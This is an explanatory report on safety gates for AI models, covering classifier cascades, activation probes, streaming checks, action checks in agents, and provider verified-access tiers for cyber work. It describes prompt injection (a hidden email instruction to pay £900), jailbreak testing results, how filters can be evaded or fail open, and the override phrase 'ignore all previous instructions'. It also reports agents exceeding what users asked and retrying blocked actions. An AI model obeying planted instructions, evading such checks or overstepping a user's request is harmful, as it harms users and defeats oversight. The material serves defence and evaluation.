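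The researchers then trained the classifier on four collections of malicious prompts and tested it on five others. It confidently cleared 72% of the malicious prompts, so they never reached the language model. Words missing from the training data had almost no weight in the classifier's score, so a prompt made of such words looked harmless instead of doubtful. A cascade that escalates only doubtful cases cannot catch these errors, and Majhi and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold is not enough.

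An operator can at least detect the problem by sending a small random sample of cleared prompts to the more compute-intensive stage. This would quickly reveal a failure this large if malicious prompts were common, but it is much less useful when they are rare because the sample will seldom contain any.

### Linear probes

Since the first stage accounted for 77% of the cost of Anthropic's cascade, the obvious improvement was a much cheaper first stage. A linear probe is close to free because the main model has already done most of the work. As the model processes each token, its layers compute activations and normally discard them after use. The probe multiplies each activation *x* by a fixed weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

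score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

With activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and a constant of −2, the sum is 1 and the score is about 0.73. A real probe has thousands of inputs, and its builders find the weights by training it on labelled examples.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation required for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

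The probe must score an answer while the model is writing it, although the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the shared paragraph's score towards 0.5. The researchers instead give the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so a harmless opening can keep a low score. They also average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't stop an answer.

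On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, the probe did better than the cascade's original first stage and almost as well as its second, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

Google DeepMind has deployed similar probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that simple probes fail on long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over the whole text missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts but 99% in very long ones, where a few harmful lines hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

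The researchers' preferred probe uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed 9% and 3%. A small neural network processes the activations first, so the probe is no longer strictly linear, but it still needs very little compute. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade from a probe and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, this means the cascade escalates about one prompt in fifty to Flash, if those prompts are of average length. The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars on the test results are wide and mostly overlap.

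### The cost and flag rate of Anthropic's final system

In Anthropic's final system, a linear probe inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange as the model writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. If its own cost is zero, the formula gives a mean of 0.055 times the second stage's cost, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. That is an eightfold reduction, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same factor. They compare four systems, with the oldest set to 100 for computing cost:

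| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a more than 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Compared with the separate classifiers, the final system uses about 29 times less compute.

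Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same work, puts the added compute at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation. The 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute to run.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored live traffic but its verdicts didn't affect users. Out of a million requests, it would have escalated about 55,000 and refused about 500.

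Anthropic's post calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, and some of the refused queries may have been harmful. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is probably no higher than about 0.05%.

Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from its first system's refusal rate of 0.38%. But in the table, the drop from the separate classifiers is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The threshold and the traffic also affect refusal rates, so the 87% drop shouldn't be attributed to the new design alone.

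The system's compute use and flag rate don't measure how much it misses. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. These counts are too small to prove that the final system is stronger, but they give no sign that using less compute made it weaker.

### Without the model's activations

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, but a bank that rents a model through an API normally receives only text. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, so a company that switches models needs a new probe. Chen gives both points as reasons to build a separate classifier, which can screen prompts for any model.

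*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as the first stage of a cascade, but notes that the savings depend on getting the activations without extra computation. If the bank ran an open model only to obtain activations, all of that model's computation would count against the savings.

A probe can't examine a prompt before the model reads it, because the activations don't exist until then. The proxy can still hold the answer until the probe produces a score. But a probe in the provider's model can't stop account numbers in the prompt from reaching that provider.

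HiddenLayer's later patent, *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, describes a way around this using a stand-in model that imitates some or all of the real one. The stand-in processes the prompt first, and a classifier examines the stand-in's activations to decide whether to pass the prompt to the real model. The operator must therefore run a second model on every request. HiddenLayer suggests storing the stand-in's parameters at lower precision to make it faster, but the check would still take far more compute than an ordinary probe.

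Unlike the patent with the ten arrangements, this one reports a test. Classifiers trained on the activations of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, were about 99.9% accurate. But all the malicious prompts came from a single competition and all the harmless ones from a different collection, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart. Prompts from a bank's customers and from people trying to fool its assistant may be much more alike.

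## Checking the prompt, the answer or the action

Wherever the analysis engine runs, its operator also has to decide when in the exchange to run it. An earlier check can prevent more, but it has less evidence to go on. Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant how fraudsters talk people into moving their savings. The model might answer with a list of warning signs, or with a script that a fraudster could read out over the phone. If the operator checks the question, the engine has to predict which answer the model will give. Checking the answer avoids that prediction, but the model has already written the answer by then.

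| Check | What the engine reads | What it has to guess | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request and any earlier conversation | What the model will answer | The model has computed nothing |
| Answer | The text so far | What the user asked for | The model has written some or all of the answer |
| Exchange | The request and the text so far | How the answer will continue | The same |
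| Action | The command or tool call that an agent proposes | What it will do, and whether the user wanted it | The agent may have taken earlier actions |

### When the prompt is enough

A prompt check works best when the verdict depends only on the prompt. A live password is sensitive whatever the model answers, so PolicyGuard loses nothing by checking early. Questions outside an assistant's purpose can also be identified from the prompt alone. *Persona Guardrail* describes a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, built from descriptions of what each agent is for and what it should refuse. The check can flag a request for medical advice in a ride-booking app, for example, without seeing an answer. On Uber's own benchmark, which covers both requests and answers, it wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a generic guardrail.

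The question about fraud is harder because it is a reasonable one to ask a bank's assistant, and only some answers are harmful. A strict prompt check would turn away worried customers, and a lenient one would rely on the model to answer sensibly.

A prompt check can also run at the same time as the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, describes both arrangements. A blocking check finishes before the main model starts. A parallel check adds less delay, but the model's work is wasted if the check rejects the prompt. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too expensive or too risky. With a parallel check, an agent may have already sent an email by the time the check finishes. Parallel checks are much safer for a chatbot, because the proxy can hold the chatbot's answer until the verdict arrives.

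### The exchange-classifier experiment

A classifier that reads only the answer lacks context. For example, "Yes, up to four times a day" is good advice about one medicine but dangerous about another. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether reading the prompt and the answer together helps.

The researchers' older system had one classifier for prompts and a smaller one that checked answers without the prompt. The new system had a single exchange classifier. It first checked the prompt alone, so it could stop a request before the model answered. It then checked the answer in batches of tokens as the model wrote, each time with the prompt and the earlier text available. The researchers set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

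Testers then competed for rewards by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A finding counted as high-risk if a single method worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk findings | 13 | 2 |
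| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Findings per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the other's, which fits the general expectation that context helps against disguised requests. It also refused about half as much live traffic, so it probably didn't get the lower rate just by blocking more.

Two findings are very few, though. If both systems were equally strong, each of the 15 findings would have had a chance of 226/921, or about 24.5%, of being one against the exchange classifier. The chance of two or fewer would then be

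0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

Luck alone would therefore produce a result this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The calculation also treats the findings as independent, although one skilled tester may have produced several of them.

The exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference in models matters much, because earlier work found that the strength of the whole system depends mostly on the strength of its classifiers.

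The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the old answer classifier did, which is why it cost about 50% more. This difference seems more important, because some of the improvement may come from the larger model and not from the context. A fairer test would use the larger model in both classifiers.

Anthropic's later cascade and its final system with a probe also judge whole exchanges. Together, the three exchange-based systems had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. Comparing this rate with 13 in 695,000 by the same calculation gives a chance of between 4 and 5%. But the later systems used newer classifiers, and their testers had some new questions and different rewards, so the pooled figure is better evidence for Anthropic's whole redesign than for the exchange classifier alone.

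### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, the gate checks them in batches of 20, and each check takes 200 milliseconds. The model finishes the first batch after 0.4 seconds, and the verdict arrives at 0.6 seconds, when the model has written 30 tokens. If the proxy releases each token immediately, the user sees all 30, roughly a line and a half of text, before the first verdict. If the proxy holds each batch until it has been checked, the user sees only checked text but waits about 0.6 seconds for the first words.

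The table extends the example to an answer of 200 tokens. It assumes that a check takes 200 milliseconds however much text it covers.

| Arrangement | First words | Last words | Tokens shown before the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then release it | 4.2 s | 4.2 s | 0 |
| Hold each batch while the model pauses | 0.6 s | 6.0 s | 0 |
| Hold each batch while the model continues | 0.6 s | 4.2 s | 0 |
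| Release everything at once | almost at once | 4.0 s | 30 |

Holding each batch while the model continues is the best of the three safe arrangements. The delay doesn't build up, because the engine checks one batch while the model writes the next. This works only if checking a batch takes no longer than writing one. In this example, if batches had fewer than 10 tokens, the checks would fall further behind with each batch.

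*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement with batches that end at punctuation marks, about 10 tokens each. Its classifier takes 36 milliseconds per check. For an average answer of 16 batches, pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps generating during the checks, at up to 160 tokens a second, only the final check adds a delay at the end of the answer, of 36 milliseconds. The researchers calculated these figures by replaying recorded answers. The user still has to wait for the first batch, which would take about a quarter of a second at 50 tokens a second.

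Frequent checks also cause more false alarms, because one wrong verdict out of 16 is enough to stop a harmless answer. Yu and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point, averaged over five test sets. If the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.5% per check would be enough to produce that figure. An operator who tests a classifier on complete answers and then runs it on every sentence should expect more false alarms than the test showed.

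The classifier flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences, but if the verdict comes only at the second sentence, the user already has the first. Stopping early also saves computation. On the test set with the largest savings, the classifier flagged a harmful answer after reading, on average, under 5% of it, which saved about 450 tokens.

A check on a partial answer still involves some guessing. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful the likely continuations are and can stop an answer before anything forbidden appears. It missed fewer harmful answers than a comparable classifier trained to find the point where an answer turns harmful. But a forecast can also stop an answer that would have turned out fine, because an assistant's list of the warning signs of fraud might open with the same sentence as a fraudster's script.

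Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services both hold text for checking by default. Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that this adds some delay but improves accuracy. In 2023, Microsoft described an optional mode without the wait, which only approved customers could use. It warned that users might receive some harmful text before the filter flagged it.

The chip maker NVIDIA also offers filtering software, and its *Working with Streaming Output* reports that the first token took 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. Those tests used default settings, which release text before checking it in chunks of 200 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the user would have four seconds' worth of text before the first check began. If the software held each chunk until it had been checked, most of the speed gain would probably disappear. NVIDIA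 notes that smaller chunks shorten the wait but require more checks. The software also carries over tokens from the previous chunk, 50 in those tests, to give the filter context for sentences that span two chunks.

### Taking back text

A service that releases text immediately can try to withdraw it afterwards. FINOS describes a design that cancels the stream and removes the text from the screen when the filter finds a problem, but warns that this leaves the text briefly exposed.

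How much the window matters depends on the length of the harmful part. Thirty tokens can easily contain a password or an account number, but only a small piece of a working exploit. An operator worried about leaked account numbers should therefore hold the text back, even if it lets other answers stream.

Removal also depends on the software that displays the answer. The bank can program its own app to delete a paragraph, but it can't delete what a customer's program has already saved from the API, and an attacker will save everything. Deleting text therefore helps people who never wanted it, such as a customer whom the model has insulted, but does almost nothing against someone who asked for harmful text on purpose.

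### What an agent reads and does

An agent reads much more than the message a user types, and some of that material comes from strangers. Anthropic's checks on Claude Fable 5 therefore cover everything the model reads, including content from connected sources.

Suppose the bank's assistant can now make payments, and an employee asks it to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to pay £900 to a stranger. Her typed request is harmless, so a check on that alone finds nothing. A check on the email might detect the instruction. If it doesn't and the model obeys, the final answer may still be a good summary, so a check on the answer finds nothing either. A check on the proposed payment has the clearest evidence, because the employee never asked for a payment.

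Microsoft's guardrails for agents can run at four points: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. They check tool calls and responses only if the operator configures them to. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, an agent filters violence only in the input and output, so violent content can pass to and from its tools unscanned. A separate Microsoft specification defines eight points, including one before and one after every tool call.

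OpenAI's tools for developers have similar gaps. When several agents work in a chain, prompt checks run only for the first agent, and answer checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. OpenAI advises developers to put a check next to any tool that can change something. Uber's check doesn't inspect intermediate actions, though it might still stop a bad final answer that results from them.

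For security work, OpenAI recommends reviewing each sensitive tool call against a written scope before it runs. If the bank hires a firm to test its login page with an agent, the scope might name the test server, the permitted techniques and the dates. The reviewer, a person or a separate program, checks the call's target, action, arguments and time, and who or what is making it, against the scope.

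A scan of the payroll server is outside the scope, so the gate denies it. If the agent tries to restart the test server and the scope doesn't mention restarts, the call waits for a person to review it, and the gate denies the call if nobody replies. The software can save the agent's state and resume the same run hours later. OpenAI's own cybersecurity checks on API traffic are separate from this review, so the bank or the testing firm has to build the review.

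### An action check in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, an action check in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Fixed rules allow actions that only read data, as well as edits to files inside the project. A classifier judges everything else, such as commands that delete data or contact other machines.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate probe scans those contents and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

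Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A good action check therefore has to read at least part of the prompt.

The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a piece of work doesn't necessarily permit overwriting its shared history.

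A blocked agent gets the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm usually adds just one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. This cap also limits the problem Ray observed, where a blocked agent does harm through a new attempt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, including one in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without an action check, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is weak evidence of what the check adds.

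### Are people better reviewers?

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

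Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. Even so, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests.

These figures are a problem for any design that pauses ambiguous actions for a person to review. Asking less often should help, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. The type of request seems to matter too, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A reviewer at the bank would probably do better with a few requests a day, each showing the exact payment beside the employee's original instruction, than with constant pop-ups.

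### Could action checks replace prompt checks?

The software company Red Hat is sceptical of filters that read text. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) calls them a safety net at best and recommends designs that limit the damage a deceived agent can do. Red Hat doesn't propose replacing prompt checks with action checks, but its criticisms support part of a case for doing so:

1. Attackers can always get some malicious text past a prompt check.
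2. The harm happens only when the agent acts.
3. An action is easier to judge than a text.
4. The gate can check every action.

If all four premises are true, the bank could stop checking prompts and check only actions.

Red Hat gives two reasons for the first premise. One is Brauchler's point that attackers can trick a filter that is itself a language model. The filter also has to be fast, so it is usually less capable than the main model and may fail to interpret text that the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would slow down every request and use more computing power.

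This argument is largely right about prompt checks. It is less convincing against an exchange classifier, which can also read the main model's response, or a probe, which uses the main model's own activations. An imperfect filter is also useful in front of another check. Suppose a check on emails misses 20% of planted instructions and an action check misses 17% of the resulting payments. If the misses are unrelated, only 3.4% get past both checks. Auto mode's design makes unrelated misses more likely, because its action classifier never reads the planted text.

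The second premise is false when the text itself is harmful, which was also the limit of NCC Group's design. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous without a tool call, and so is a list of the bank's account holders shown to a stranger. One could count sending the answer as an action, but the engine would have to read the answer to judge it, which makes it an answer check. An action check also comes too late to keep passwords from reaching an outside provider.

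The third premise holds when a written rule settles the question, such as a daily limit on payments. It holds less well when the question is whether the user agreed, as the 17% miss rate shows. Checking for agreement also doesn't help when the user is the attacker. The false administrator wants the list of account holders, so a check that only compares the action with the request would approve it. Auto mode partly deals with this through a few prohibitions that the user can't override, such as the ban on sending secrets outside. The bank needs to check what each customer may see, and an ordinary table of permissions does that better than a classifier.

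The fourth premise depends on how carefully the operator has connected everything, and the gaps in Microsoft's and OpenAI's default arrangements show how easily an action can go unchecked. When one agent delegates a task to a second agent, the instruction arrives where a user's message normally would, so a check on the second agent may mistake it for the user's permission. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request. Some harm comes from a series of actions that are harmless individually, such as many small payments to one stranger. The engine can detect such a series only if it keeps a record of earlier actions.

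The argument shows that an agent with powerful tools needs an action check, however the operator filters its prompts. It is not a reason to remove the prompt check, and it does not apply to a chatbot that only produces text.

Red Hat also describes a rule that would reduce how much either check has to catch. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change data or send it out. The bank's email assistant has all three. If the bank took away its ability to make payments and send messages, the hidden instruction could still spoil the summary, but the assistant couldn't transfer the £900.

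## Who should run the gate: provider, company or application

Suppose the bank's security engineer pastes the code of the bank's login page into a coding assistant. She asks it to find the flaw that lets people sign in without a password, and to write a script that proves the flaw is real. A software company made the assistant, the traffic passes through the bank's own proxy, and the model belongs to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Any of the three could run a gate, but they have different evidence about her:

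| Question | Provider | Bank's gateway | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she work in security? | Only if the bank has said so | Yes, from the staff directory | Only if her login includes her role |
| Does the bank own the code? | No | Yes, with a list of the bank's software | Probably, from the project she has open |
| Did anyone approve the test? | No | Only with access to the approval records | Yes, if she started from an approved task |
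| Are other customers sending the same code? | Yes | No | Only if its maker collects prompts |

None of these questions can be answered from the wording of the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or planning to break into it.

### The provider

A customer can remove its own gate but not the provider's, because every request to a hosted model runs on servers where the provider can require a check. The provider can also notice an attacker who spreads one job over accounts at 20 companies, and it can put a probe inside the model. Most importantly, the provider's gate still works when the customer is the attacker, since a customer who rents a model to write malware won't install a filter against it.

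However, the provider's gate covers only that provider's models. In the same February 2026 post, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cybersecurity skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

The weaker premise is that the provider can judge what it sees. Without the answers in the table, the provider has to treat the engineer much like a burglar with the same code, so it blocks broadly. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

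A provider can narrow what the gate blocks by changing the rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can now use that model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to this change. The first half of the engineer's request should therefore usually get through, but the script may be blocked.

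### Verified access

Providers can also ask customers for the missing context. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers incident investigation, malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems the customer may test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks.

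Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how the tiers changed the gate on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic used a benchmark of ten challenges that require the model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages, with five attempts at each:

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
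| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 trials, or 68% of the total. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, so on this test an approved tester loses no performance by using Red Team Access.

The 46 blocks under Defense Access are mostly the intended result, because that tier isn't meant for attacks. But the benchmark contains no ordinary defensive work, so it doesn't measure how often the tier interrupts someone analysing malware. Repeated attempts at one challenge also tend to end the same way, so the 50 trials are weaker evidence than 50 separate tasks would be.

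The engineer's script would probably fall under Defense Access, since it only proves that a flaw exists. At OpenAI it might need the higher of two tiers, Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks and lists exploit development, rather than Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work. If the flaw were in the bank's interbank transfer system, the bank would need Anthropic's Specialized Access, for which Anthropic and the US government review every new applicant together.

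The ordinary gate still applies to some of the engineer's requests after she is approved. At OpenAI, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for her, and she has to turn it on in the coding app before making a request. Programs that call the newer GPT-6.1 Terra through the API must specify Daybreak in each call; otherwise, the standard safeguards apply.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, so an engineer with Blue has to choose between a newer model and a more lenient gate. OpenAI warns that even after approval, the system may block a request that is too ambiguous, or the model itself may refuse.

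Users must do a good deal to get and keep verified access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and attest to security controls. Companies with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which until then expire every seven days. OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check and register a physical security key. These requirements are reasonable because anyone who steals a verified login also gets the more lenient gate.

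Having the provider run the gate also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic's programme normally requires customers to let the company keep their data and have people review automated flags. Companies that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for now. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data on cloud servers they control. That should suit the bank, but it would protect the public from a dishonest customer only if the customer can't secretly delete the records.

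A security practitioner's blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares verified access to the checks banks run on their customers. A bank establishes who a customer is, learns the customer's normal activity, and examines risky customers more closely. The comparison fits the identity check best. Anthropic can know that an engineer works for a bank without knowing whether her manager approved today's test, and an engineer with a grudge would have the same access.

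Verification can also shut out honest people. Neither provider accepts applications from individuals for its attack-testing tier. OpenAI once removed some verified individuals' access after a technical error in its own process and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

An approved company also can't extend its approval to its own customers. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak for traffic from a company's customers. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms whose staff operate the model and deliver only finished work, but it hasn't yet opened the programme to products that customers operate themselves. The maker of a code scanner therefore can't get a lenient gate for its users by promising to check them itself.

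### Different gates for the same model

A provider may run different gates for different customers. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it updated its own apps and platform first and listed the cloud services as "to follow". For a while, the same question could get an answer in Claude's app and a refusal through Amazon.

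The model's name would have given the bank no reason to expect this. The bank would also have learned little about the gate its own programs were using by testing the one in the app.

Verified access differs by seller too. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with special arrangements for their data. Customers who use Claude inside another company's coding tool can't get Specialized Access at all. OpenAI's Blue tier on Bedrock uses GPT-5.6 Sol, while its own API also offers the tier with GPT-6 Sol.

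Anthropic keeps some control over these sales. AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5* confirms that the model's biology and cybersecurity classifiers also block requests on Bedrock. AWS announced at the model's launch that Anthropic would require 30 days of data retention there. Prices for refusals may differ, though. The model card lists all refusals before any output as free, whereas Anthropic charges for some of them on its own platform, but the card may predate that charge.

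### The company

A company can write rules that no provider would think of. Common safety classifiers have fixed categories such as violence and harassment. Park and colleagues point out that a company can't add "unreleased product roadmaps" without retraining the classifier. PolicyGuard instead follows a written policy. One of its rules blocks text with Korean markings for confidential documents, because many of the developers it was designed for write in Korean. Refining the whole policy took about 15 minutes and ten added lines.

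How well a gate works depends on its classifier as well as its policy. With the same policy, the gate stopped 96.5% of sensitive prompts using the main model, 89.7% using Ministral 8B, 86.4% using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.1% using Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's abstract gives the range across the four models as 86.4% to 96.5%, which omits the Llama result. A company that swaps the classifier to save money should run the full test again.

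Many companies would put such rules in a gateway, a proxy through which all their programs reach outside models. Open Identity Platform's *Prompt Injection Mitigation in AI Systems Using API Gateway* publishes a small working example. For each request, the gateway does the following:

1. It rejects the request if the model isn't on an approved list or if the messages exceed 10,000 characters in total.
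2. It replaces any standing instructions from the application with its own.
3. It repairs scrambled versions of seven suspicious words, so that "ignroe" becomes "ignore".
4. It rejects messages that match any of six patterns, such as "ignore all previous instructions".
5. It asks a language model whether the text is an injection, and rejects the request if any reply is something other than "SAFE".
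6. It forwards the request to the main model, and converts characters in the answer that a web browser might run as code.

In the published test, a prompt that begins with "ignroe all previous instructions" and asks for a list of the top-paying clients gets a 403 error. This is close to the protection the bank needs against the false administrator.

The same gateway would work badly for the engineer. About 300 lines of code would exceed the length limit. In shorter code, the word repair in step 3 would replace every line break and indentation with a single space, which changes what the code does in some programming languages. Step 2 would delete whatever the coding assistant had told the model about its task. The gateway would also convert the quotation marks and brackets in the returned script, so it wouldn't run until she changed them back.

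The example also shows how easily a check can fail unnoticed. The gateway is set to remove blocks of code from answers, but the published output still contains one because the gateway converts the marks around the block before it looks for them. In step 5, the program tests whether every reply is "SAFE". An empty list of replies also passes this test, so the gateway would fail open in that case.

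Open Identity Platform calls the example a proof of concept and tells readers to adapt it. Most of its rules suit a public website chatbot. But a bank with one gateway for 30 applications would need different rules for many of those applications, and the people who know what those rules should be mostly work on the applications.

The larger weakness is the assumption that traffic goes through the gateway. Staff can avoid it by using personal phones, and the bank also has to consider technical routes around it. The example handles only the address for OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, but OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6.1 Terra only for API requests that use its newer Responses format. If the bank's gateway had the same limit, the engineer would either lose the access the bank had applied for or have to go around the gateway.

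### The application

A request for a login exploit is normal in a security-testing tool but very odd in an app for booking meeting rooms, and the developer knows which kind of application it is. The application can also record which project the engineer has open and whether a command would contact the test server or the live one. Uber's check for its own agents missed far fewer bad messages than a generic guardrail, which shows how much a description of the task can help.

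But the developer has to build the check. OpenAI says that trusted access only determines which models a customer may use, and doesn't configure the customer's tools, environment or the scope of a test. Besides the review of tool calls already described, it advises developers to limit file and network access separately and to keep logs. OpenAI's own coding product includes a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. An agent that the engineer's colleague wrote over a weekend might use the same model without any of these safeguards.

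A busy developer has reason to skip the check, since it takes work, slows the application and produces complaints, while most of the harm from a missed attack falls on other people. Anyone can write an application, and an attacker who builds his own will leave the check out, so application gates can't protect the public from malicious developers.

The bank has more power over its own developers. It can approve only applications that include the check, and it can set its proxy to refuse traffic from the rest. PolicyGuard also combines the two approaches, with the company writing the policy and a hook in the coding agent applying it to each prompt.

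### Two gates in a row

If the bank runs a gateway and the provider runs its own gate, the engineer's request must pass both. Suppose each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, a harmless request passes both with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so together they block 1.99%. Out of a million harmless requests, the second gate raises false alarms from 10,000 to 19,900.

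The benefit depends on how often both gates miss the same attack. Let *e* be the error rate of each gate and *r* the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always fail together. Both make the same mistake on a share of requests equal to

*e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*).

An attack gets through only if both miss it, so this formula gives the combined miss rate. A false alarm from either gate is enough to block a request, so the combined false-positive rate is 2*e* minus the same expression. If each gate also misses 10% of harmful requests, the results are:

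| Correlation | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | about 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

The two gates' false alarms may be more or less correlated than their misses. Attackers will look for prompts that get past both gates, so the real miss rate is likely higher than the 1% in the first row.

Even if the two gates' errors are independent, the second gate may not be worth adding. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests were harmful. One gate would miss ten of them and two would miss one, so the second gate would stop nine more harmful requests. It would also wrongly block about 9,900 more harmless ones. Adding it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss might be that bad when someone asks for help with a weapon, but not for most of what a bank's staff could ask.

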